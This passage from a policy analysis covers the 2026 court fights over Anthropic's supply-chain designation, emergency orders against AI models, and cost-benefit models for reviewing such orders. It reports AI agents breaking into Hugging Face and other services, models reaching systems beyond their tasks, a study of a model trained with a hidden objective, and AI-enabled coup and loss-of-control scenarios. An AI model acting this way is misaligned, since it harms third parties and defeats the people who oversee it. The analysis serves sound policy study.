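Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26, which blocks a measure while a case continues. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising its contracting position in the press, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. She also found that the department had not shown how a company that insists on usage limits might commit sabotage. The government appealed on April 2. On August 27 Lin made the block permanent, and she called the designation illegal and baseless, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation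 was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

The FASCSA case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on April 8 to pause the designation. The judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm and promised to handle the case quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they held that the company had not shown that its speech was chilled during the case, MeriTalk reported.

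On September 25 the court upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the statute doesn't require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic thought a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent.

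The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first, as FASCSA requires. It called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A right to be heard before an order takes effect gives a company little protection if officials can ignore it and still win in court.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and it was still pending two days later. Morse expects the full court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings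 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). According to the latest reports before December 2026, Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that it would release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners. It was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release. Perez describes the company as complying under protest, and press reports date the general release to about July 9.

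No order required OpenAI to agree to the delay. The executive order Trump signed on June 2 let developers choose whether to show the government new models before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory approval. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because officials had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. One person told Axios that the Fable order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the executive order's voluntary process.

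There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, and a two-week delay may have been a sensible precaution for a model with advanced hacking skills. But the government can make a request without written grounds or legal authority, so a court has much less to examine than it would with an order.

### Telling pretext from honest haste

A hurried official and one using a pretext can send the same letter. Several signs help tell them apart, although each can also appear when officials act in good faith.

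The first is prior conflict, which gives officials a motive to punish a company. It is plain in the designation, which Hegseth announced as soon as the negotiations failed. It is less clear in the Fable order. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation only days before the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) takes its title from an administration official's complaint about Anthropic. But a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, and the warning had come from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Some of the earlier friction also concerned security. Weeks before the order, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. After that, officials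 might sincerely have trusted the company less. Governments and large developers deal with each other constantly, so almost any emergency order will follow some quarrel.

A legal tool that does not fit the stated danger is also suspicious. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreign national. Commerce had also long held that using software remotely is not an export. As written, the order would have left an American criminal free to use Fable. The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that officials really wanted to block everyone. If so, they concealed the scope of their order, but an honest official would also have lacked a suitable law. A poor legal fit will be stronger grounds for suspicion once a proper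 emergency power exists, because an official who avoids that power will have to explain why.

The government's choice of tool looks worse in the case of the designation. If the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse an order in combat, it could have stopped using Claude. Hegseth's first announcement instead barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The formal designation was narrower, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. Contractors also build Claude into systems that the military uses, so the risk of a refusal could extend to those systems.

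It also matters whether officials treated similar cases alike. Anthropic showed that competing models could do what Fable did in Amazon's report, yet those models stayed online. An official told Axios that the competing models did not match Mythos. Both comparisons are fair, because the bypass exposed ordinary abilities but the model behind the safeguards was exceptional. The government issued no emergency order against OpenAI over the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later, when an order could no longer have prevented the break-in.

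It is hard to infer the Pentagon's motive from how it treated other companies. OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms, so no other developer was in Anthropic's position. The government usually reserves the label for companies linked to foreign opponents. Using it against an American company was therefore unusual, but that does not show the motive.

Within three days of the Fable order, officials and news reports had given at least four explanations for it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists Amazon's warning, unauthorised Chinese access and general fears about cybersecurity. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order, which is the most troubling explanation because that order created no binding duties. If the explanations changed after the event, that would suggest the first ones were not real,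 but different officials may also have had different worries from the start. No document now public recorded the reasons on June 12, so it is impossible to tell which happened.

The designation is better documented. In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That claim had come closest to alleging sabotage in the ordinary sense. The government relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. Lawyers often abandon weak arguments, but the remaining case looked much more like a disagreement over contract terms.

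Finally, officials may demand things that would not reduce the danger. Commerce lifted the Fable order after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique, as one would expect if the technique was the real concern. Anthropic also promised early access to future models, staff for joint research and significant computing power for government testing. These commitments go well beyond blocking one technique. But Anthropic says they combine existing work with its own new proposals, and no public document shows which of them officials asked for.

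Whether the government's demand addressed the danger behind the designation depends on how one defines that danger. Letting the military use Claude for all lawful purposes would address the risk that Claude may refuse an order, but it has nothing to do with sabotage. Lin defined the danger as sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit majority defined it as the risk of refusal. The majority also treated the contract dispute as an answer to the retaliation claim, because it meant that Hegseth was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its public advocacy.

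The signs of pretext are stronger for the designation than for the Fable order, where the evidence fits an honest overreaction at least as well as it fits pretext. Yet two courts spent months on essentially the same facts about the designation and disagreed about the motive. A judge with one day would have little chance of settling that question, but could more easily check whether the evidence supports the stated danger and whether the order goes further than the danger requires.

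### How an order can end before a court rules

The Fable order lasted 18 days. Lin's preliminary injunction, the quickest ruling in the designation cases, came 23 days after the designation. A court can act faster in urgent cases, but a company whose main product is offline may not want to depend on that.

Anthropic negotiated with Commerce instead of suing, as Mondaq notes. Its legal arguments were plausible, given how far Lutnick had stretched the export rules, but winning in court would have taken longer than a deal, which could bring the models back immediately. Even after losing, Commerce could have issued a better-drafted order. Anthropic also needed the government's goodwill for later releases. Companies face more pressure to settle when an order does more damage, whether or not the order is lawful.

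Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. It called the harm from losing Fable "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later. Federal courts generally decide only live disputes, so ending an order can end the case against it. They make an exception for government actions that are likely to recur but too brief for a court to review in time. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would help a challenger argue for that exception but also gives Anthropic a reason to avoid further conflict.

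Settlement has advantages. Anthropic and the government fixed the reported bypass in under three weeks, and they probably understood the technical details better than a judge would have. The disadvantage is that nobody with the power to overturn the order decided whether it was justified. A court did rule on the designation, partly because it stayed in place and Anthropic could not settle without giving up the limits it had fought to keep.

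Short time limits alone may not prevent abuse, because a shorter order is more likely to end before a court can rule on it. Unless review continues after an order ends, an official could impose a series of brief orders, win concessions each time and never have to defend one.

The threat of export controls can also remain after an order ends. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice-chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use them again on a company that does not "cooperate". The settlement left the legal theory behind those controls untested, so the next developer to receive such a letter will have to guess whether a court would uphold it.

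## Calculating when a safeguard is worth its delay

The officials who forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026 could not tell that day whether the danger was real. Anyone who uses an emergency power over an AI system will probably face the same uncertainty, so those drafting the power have to decide how sure an official should be before acting. They also have to decide whether a check on that official prevents enough abuse to justify the delay.

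A short calculation can help with each decision. Nobody has reliable figures for either calculation, but doing the arithmetic shows which figures matter most and how wrong a guess would have to be to change the answer.

### How sure an official needs to be

Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that an emergency is genuine. Let M be the harm that acting now would avert, and let F be the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, because the harm happens only if the emergency is genuine. Issuing the order has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the order is a mistake only if there is no emergency. The official should therefore act if

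p × M > (1 − p) × F

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $1 billion and acting now would avert $99 billion of harm, p* is 1%. An official who sees a 2% chance of an emergency should act, because doing nothing has an expected cost of $1.98 billion and issuing the order has an expected cost of $0.98 billion. Yet 49 out of 50 such orders would be false alarms.

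Only the ratio of M to F affects the threshold. If both were ten times larger, the threshold would still be 1%. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof* (2012). Courts usually justify a strict standard of proof by the high stakes for the defendant, but high stakes can also make it worse to acquit a guilty person. So an official who says only that "the stakes are enormous" has not shown that weak evidence is enough.

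M covers only the harm the order would avert. If an agent has probably copied itself out of reach, so a shutdown has a one-in-ten chance of stopping it, M falls to $9.9 billion and the threshold rises to about 9%.

M also depends on what would happen if the official waited. Suppose a judge could establish the truth in a day, and waiting that day had a 2% chance of making the order too late. Acting today instead of tomorrow would avert 2% of $99 billion, or $1.98 billion. A false alarm would also cost less, because the judge would lift the order after a day. If a needless day offline costs $50 million, the threshold for acting before the judge rules is about 2.5%. An official who puts the chance of an emergency at 2% should therefore wait for this judge, but should act at once if there will be no review.

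### Why a low threshold is easy to exploit

A 1% threshold makes sense for an official who reports figures honestly, but it also helps anyone who merely asserts a catastrophe. A developer will struggle to prove that the chance of an emergency is below 1%. The official who wants the order will often supply the estimate of M, and claiming that $999 billion is at stake instead of $99 billion lowers the threshold to 0.1%. An official acting on a pretext can therefore make up for weak evidence by describing a worse disaster. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a victim's wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

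A statute could require a minimum probability of an emergency, however large the claimed catastrophe. That would make exaggeration less useful, but it would also block some orders that officials ought to issue. Suppose the minimum is 5%, the chance of an emergency is 4%, and the true costs are still $1 billion for a needless order and $99 billion for failing to act in an emergency. The expected cost is $3.96 billion for doing nothing and $0.96 billion for issuing the order, so obeying the minimum costs $3 billion on average. Whether the minimum is worth that cost depends on how often officials exaggerate.

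Another remedy is to give the official's claim little weight. A claim of catastrophe is evidence of one only if officials make such claims more often when the danger is real. Server logs held by another company are harder to fake than a claim, so they should count for more.

### How judges and legal scholars weigh the same errors

American judges face a similar problem with preliminary injunctions, because they have to decide before a trial has shown who is right. In 1986 a federal appeals judge, Richard Posner, turned that decision into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, had tried to drop its American distributor. The distributor sued and won an injunction that kept the contract alive until trial, and Posner's court upheld it. Under his formula, a judge should grant an injunction only if

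P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. This is the threshold formula with different letters. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should get an injunction only if Hp is more than 1.5 times Hd.

Posner counted only irreparable harm because a court can order compensation for other harm after the trial. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover Hospital Products' losses if the injunction proved mistaken. A government could similarly promise to compensate a developer for a mistaken shutdown. That might keep the developer in business, but taxpayers would bear the loss and the developer's customers would still lose access.

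Judge Swygert objected in dissent that the majority never gave a number for any of the variables, and he doubted that anyone could. He also predicted that lawyers would dress their arguments "in quantitative clothing". A law review article, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, went further and called Posner's effort "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner had accepted that judges usually cannot quantify these factors. He offered the formula as a summary of what courts already weighed, not as a new legal standard.

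Used that way, the formula helps because a judge must consider both mistakes to apply it. Swygert's worry is more serious for an emergency order, because an official can present impressive figures before the developer can challenge them.

Posner's formula treats the decision as a single choice between granting and refusing an injunction, while Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, treats it as one in a series. He argues that an injunction's main purpose is to stop one side from doing something irreversible, such as demolishing a disputed house, before the court can give a useful remedy. In his view, a judge should weigh the irreparable harm on both sides and rely less on predicting the winner, because hurried predictions are often wrong. The judge can also limit an injunction to a day, a week or a month and reconsider it as evidence arrives.

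This approach favours a short emergency order against an AI system, with later review, because the order protects against irreversible harm while the judge learns more. The order's value depends on someone using that time to learn.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) deals more directly with the value of a safeguard. Officials had stopped a man's disability benefits after reading his medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. He argued that the constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The court weighed three things:

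- the importance of what the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The court decided that a later hearing was enough, partly because a successful claimant would receive back pay. Claimants waited more than a year for that hearing process to finish.

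*Mathews* needs some adjustment before it can guide an AI emergency power. The court said that procedures should reflect "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", but an emergency power exists for the rare exception. The hearing in *Mathews* would also have taken up mainly money and staff time, whereas a hearing before an AI shutdown might delay the order until it is too late to prevent harm. A drafter therefore has to include rare emergencies in the calculation and weight them by how much harm they could do.

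Kaplow explains how to account for the number of cases of each kind. He compares setting a standard of proof with choosing a medical treatment. A doctor considers how likely the patient is to have the disease, how much the treatment would help a sick patient and how much it would harm a healthy one. It would be absurd to operate on everyone with more than a 50% chance of being ill, whatever the operation involved.

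In Kaplow's model of rules that permit or prohibit future conduct, making the standard of proof slightly easier to meet blocks a few more harmful activities and a few more harmless ones. The gain is the number of harmful activities multiplied by the chance that the evidence about one falls exactly at the standard and by the net benefit of blocking it. The loss is the corresponding product for harmless activities. At the best standard, this gain equals this loss. The ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", doesn't account for how much good or harm blocking an activity does, so it could be far too strict for a potential catastrophe or far too lax for a costly shutdown over a minor risk.

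The standard can also change during a case. In *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (2017), Kaplow concludes that the best rule for an early stage differs in kind from the best rule for the final one. An early decision depends partly on whether the next stage will produce information worth its cost. By the same reasoning, evidence that justifies issuing a provisional order may not justify continuing it.

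### Putting a value on a safeguard

The threshold formula deals with one order at a time. A drafter choosing between safeguards needs to know how each would perform over many years, including years in which nothing happens:

Yearly benefit = pretextual uses per year × share of abuse harm prevented × harm per abuse

Yearly cost = genuine emergencies per year × chance that the delay is fatal × loss per emergency

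A delay is fatal here if it makes the order come too late to prevent the loss. The safeguard's net value is its benefit minus the harm caused by its delay.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, without a safeguard, officials would use the power on a pretext once every five years on average and do 50 units of harm each time. A genuine emergency happens once every twenty years on average and causes 1,000 units of harm if the order comes too late.

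A one-day prior review prevents half of the abuse harm and has a 2% chance of being fatal in a genuine emergency. Its yearly benefit is 0.2 × 50% × 50 = 5, and the yearly harm from its delay is 0.05 × 2% × 1,000 = 1, so its net value is +4. The table compares it with a fourteen-day prior review and a later review, and repeats the calculation with larger harms.

| | One-day prior review | Fourteen-day prior review | Later review |
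|---|---|---|---|
| Share of abuse harm prevented | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that the delay is fatal | 2% | 30% | 0% |
| **Net value per year:** | | | |
| Abuse harm 50, emergency loss 1,000 | +4 | −7 | **+6** |
| Abuse harm 500, emergency loss 1,000 | +49 | **+65** | +60 |
| Abuse harm 50, emergency loss 10,000 | −5 | −142 | **+6** |
| Abuse harm 500, emergency loss 10,000 | +40 | −70 | **+60** |

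Later review has the highest value in every row except the one where only the abuse harm rises. In that row the fourteen-day review is slightly better, at 65 to 60, because it prevents an extra fifth of the abuse harm, which is much larger there. With the emergency loss at 1,000, the fourteen-day review has a higher value than later review once each abuse does more than 375 units of harm.

The result for later review depends heavily on the assumption that it prevents 60% of the harm from abuse. The Fable order ended after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. If developers usually settle that quickly, later review may prevent much less. If it prevented less than 40%, it would be worth less than the one-day review in the first row.

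The table also assumes that reviewers never block or end a genuine order by mistake. In the first row, a 4% chance that a later reviewer would wrongly end an order early enough for the full loss to occur would add an expected loss of 2 units a year, reducing the net value from +6 to +4. A prior reviewer could make the same mistake by refusing an order. But the calculation also leaves out honest false alarms, and the Fable order was probably one. Including them would raise the value of any safeguard that catches some of them.

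A statute could also combine a one-day prior review with later review. With the figures in the first row, the extra day adds 1 unit of loss a year, so it is worth adding if it prevents at least another 10% of the abuse harm. If the loss per emergency is 10,000, the day adds 10 units of loss a year, which equals all the abuse harm in an average year. Later review would already have prevented some of that harm, so the extra day could not prevent enough to justify the delay.

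With the same inputs, a threshold for single orders gives little protection against pretexts. If a false alarm does 50 units of harm and an emergency does 1,000, the threshold is just under 5%. But one in five uses of the power would be genuine, since there are 0.05 emergencies and 0.2 pretexts a year, so every application would pass the threshold before anyone had read the evidence. A judge who followed the formula would refuse an order only if the evidence was at least five times as likely to accompany a pretext as a genuine emergency. A review may prevent more abuse by narrowing orders that go too far, or by discouraging dishonest officials from applying.

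### When a loss has no upper limit

Some people would object to putting 1,000 or 10,000 in the table, because an AI system might cause human extinction, a loss with no obvious upper limit. An unlimited loss outweighs everything else in the calculation, so the threshold for an order falls to zero and any delay that might be fatal has an unlimited expected loss. In the first row, the one-day review stops being worthwhile once the loss per emergency exceeds 5,000.

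An unlimited loss is an argument against later review as well as against delay. The calculation leaves later review at +6 however large the loss becomes, but it omits the chance that a later reviewer ends a genuine order by mistake. If the loss is unlimited, any such chance rules out later review, and no official could ever safely lift an order. A rule that requires every shutdown to be permanent, even when the evidence for the shutdown is weak, is of little use to a drafter.

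The harm from wrongly using emergency powers may also have no upper limit. An official could use a captured model to establish a dictatorship that nobody can remove, or shut down a system that was protecting hospitals from attack. The formula gives no answer when both sides are infinite.

A more practical approach is to try a range of large but finite losses and see whether the choice of safeguard changes. When the emergency loss in the table is multiplied by ten, later review still comes out best, and the case against long prior review becomes much stronger. So someone who thinks the danger is far greater than 1,000 has good reason to avoid delay, but not yet to avoid review. Bray similarly warns judges against trying to prevent all harm before trial.

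### When a later ruling cannot undo the abuse

The case for later review is weaker if an abusive order does permanent damage. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction against it. Posner was sceptical that the injunction caused this, but he accepted that money from the bond might arrive too late to save the company. Back pay would not have undone the harm Justice Brennan described in his *Mathews* dissent, where he wrote that Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture after his benefits stopped, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

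A small AI developer could likewise fail while it waits for a court. Step-in creates a more serious risk, because officials who have copied a model, or used it to gain power, may keep that advantage after a judge ends the order. Suppose an abusive step-in does 500 units of harm and later review can prevent only 20% of it. If the other inputs stay the same, later review is worth +20, the one-day prior review +49, and the fourteen-day review +65. Even with an emergency loss of 10,000, the one-day review is worth +40, twice as much as later review.

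A drafter could therefore reasonably require a judge's approval before step-in but let a temporary halt begin without it. Perhaps officials could halt the system at once and apply for step-in during the halt, which would also make the wait for approval less likely to be fatal. That would not help if the halt failed and only step-in could stop the system.

### How abuse can slow the next response

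The calculation treats abuse and missed emergencies as separate, but abuse could make officials more likely to miss the next emergency. A developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor on a pretext may tell officials less about its own problems. Kaplow describes a similar effect in other areas of law, where fear of a mistaken ruling discourages useful conduct. Doctors worried about malpractice claims, for example, may avoid high-risk patients.

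Suppose, again with invented figures, that each abuse makes developers less open for four years and raises the chance of missing a genuine emergency by five percentage points. With an emergency loss of 1,000, this adds 4 × 0.05 × 5% × 1,000 = 10 units to the harm of each abuse, for a total of 60, and the safeguards keep the same order. With an emergency loss of 10,000, the total harm per abuse rises to 150, and the one-day prior review improves from −5 to +5. Greater danger from AI therefore increases both the harm from delay and the value of keeping developers' trust.

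Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and pressure can also have the opposite effect. After the Fable order, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks. A developer may keep such a promise carefully or report only what it has to.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Swygert's complaint that nobody can measure the probabilities applies to every input in the table. Even a large programme with good records may not have one agreed error rate. About 3.7 million people received disability benefits in the 1974 fiscal year, yet the parties in *Mathews* put the rate at which officials' decisions were overturned at between 3.3% and 58.6%. The higher figure covered only decisions appealed past the first stage of review. The lower one covered all denials but left out those that officials had corrected at that first stage. The Supreme Court treated these figures as relevant but not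 decisive.

An AI emergency power would have far fewer cases to learn from. If genuine emergencies happened once every 200 years instead of once every 20, the fourteen-day review would be worth +6.5 in the first row and would narrowly beat later review. A decade of experience would do little to show which rate was right, because the chance of ten years without an emergency is about 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one.

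The number of pretexts is also hard to estimate, partly because the choice of safeguard can change it. Kaplow keeps the number of harmful and harmless activities fixed in his model of future conduct, but he notes that this assumption fails if the rules affect who applies for permission. An official who expects a judge to examine an order may never issue a dishonest one. Records would then show few abuses, and a legislature might wrongly conclude that it could remove the review.

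Exact figures are not always necessary, though. If later review prevents at least as much abuse as a one-day prior review, and its mistakes do no more harm, it is better whatever the emergency loss. The choice between later review and the fourteen-day review depends mainly on the ratio of expected abuse harm per year to expected emergency loss per year. With the prevention rates in the table and a 30% chance that the longer delay is fatal, the fourteen-day review is better only if that ratio is above 1.5. In the first row, the abuse harm is 10 and the emergency loss is 50. People who fear government abuse most would put the abuse harm well above the emergency loss, and people who fear loss of control most would put it far below.

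## Whether abuse of power or loss of control is the larger danger

People often disagree about how much delay an emergency order can bear because they fear different things. Those who expect a president to misuse AI will want a judge to read the evidence before an order takes effect, while those who expect AI agents to escape human control will want the agents stopped before anyone goes to court.

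### How AI could help a small group take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) details how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helps build. A few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has only weaker ones.

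Step-in powers could give officials that kind of exclusive access. But company executives, as well as presidents, might attempt such a coup, so the argument is not simply one against government power. In a survey of 350 experts by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, 75% expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about more ordinary abuse. Legislators wrote many American state emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but those laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares an AI emergency under such a law may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Public fear makes a declaration easier to win support for. Cato cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would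 destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who may use them, what they would turn off and when.

A president could also use a safety power to punish speech. In another essay, the Cato Institute imagines an administration pulling a model for being "too woke" while claiming that it is risky. Cato adds that a company cannot turn to the courts if the government never publishes its reasons. That is overstated, since Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation and one of its customers sued over the Fable order. But a challenger who has never seen the government's evidence can do little to rebut it.

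The 2026 actions against Anthropic are the best evidence that officials will stretch whatever law is available. The best evidence on secret loyalties comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The experiment shows that a developer could plausibly hide a loyalty from outsiders, but not that anyone has done so in a model people use.

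The argument is weakest where it moves from an abused order to a lasting seizure of power. Coup plotters would need step-in or some other way of getting the models, and the models would have to be good enough to replace soldiers and officials and also follow the plotters' instructions. No government has yet come close to seizing power this way.

### How people could lose control of AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make an extreme case for the danger of losing control in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, but they do not write its goals, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Humans then invented sweeteners without calories.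 They argue that a system much cleverer than people, with slightly wrong goals, would seek the resources that people live on. It would also have good reason to behave well until it could overpower people, so developers might not get a second attempt.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, draws the same practical conclusion. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, argues that slowing development would do nothing about the threat and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. ControlAI drafted a bill to ban it in Britain, which Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for national security. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence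 ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers backed the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an emergency order will probably come too late, whether or not a judge has to approve it. Their argument supports stopping development before a dangerous system exists much more than it supports giving a minister the power to stop one that has escaped.

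The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act worry about something less extreme. Rep. Nathaniel Moran said AI should keep advancing but that people must still be able to control it, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). A system could meet any of the bill's triggers and still be easy to switch off. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers that include sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding actions from monitors and causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct.

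The evidence for this milder danger grew a lot in 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also used exposed logins on at least four other services, and a person who did the same would have committed a felony. After that incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the infrastructure of three organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that models sometimes pursue tasks that their instructions forbid and, according to Mondaq, suggests that more capable models may do so in ways that are harder to detect. The institute had already warned in December 2025 that the worst case could be a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Hunt uses that warning in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to argue for an international pause.

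Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, interprets the Hugging Face incident differently. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the system had done what somebody directed it to do. He has a point, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computers. In Anthropic's case, the models had internet access by mistake, because the company had misunderstood its testing partner. But OpenAI never told its agents to attack another company, and they did so for days. The incident is good evidence that developers can fail to contain their systems, but much weaker evidence that a system will resist human control.

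That is also the weakest step in the case for extinction. A model can have goals its developers did not intend and still be too limited to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, or care too little about surviving to resist them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evidence for the last step will appear only when it is too late to act on it. This may be true, but then no observation before the catastrophe could show that they were wrong.

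### Why each danger could make the other worse

Some people think it is a mistake to choose between the two dangers. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argues that a human coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to monitor it. The commenter finds some comfort in a coup that succeeds, since AI systems that hand power back to the person who gave the orders are apparently doing as they are told.

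Fear of rogue AI can also lead governments to concentrate power. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that frontier models pose real security risks and expects governments to tighten control over them regardless of objections. He thinks most such moves are hurried, not malicious, and that officials often reverse part of them. But he thinks some part usually remains, and that over time intelligence agencies and political appointees end up with more of the technology. He therefore wants security measures that spread some power as well as concentrating it.

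From this point of view, step-in looks much worse than a halt. Taking over a dangerous model may reduce the risk of losing control of it, but it gives officials the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. If they then run the model with fewer people watching, the risk of losing control may also rise.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years, saw one another's reasoning and could then revise their ratings. Dangerous capabilities and power centralisation both ranked among the five most severe risks. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new protections. They put the chance above 10% for both risks even with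 practical protections in place.

The categories do not match the two dangers. "Dangerous capabilities" covers both a terrorist using a model and a model acting on its own. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a lasting dictatorship, so a very expensive cyberattack could get the same score as a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues accept that these outcomes may not be equally bad.

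The figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* separate the dangers more clearly. The institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026, before the summer's incidents became public. The median expert gave these answers:

| Outcome | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
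| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 | not reported | about 25% |

If the forecasts are right, democratic decline is several times more likely than the catastrophe over the next few decades, but the catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. Which danger is larger then depends on how one weighs a likely loss of freedom against an unlikely loss of so many lives. The democracy figure is also a poor measure of how often officials would abuse an emergency power, because the forecasters were thinking about surveillance, censorship and repression in general.

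The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The forecasters most often expected such an event to result from critical infrastructure errors or cyberattacks. A well-targeted order might help in those emergencies, and people can prepare for them without believing that AI will kill everyone.

### Whether officials should wait for the law

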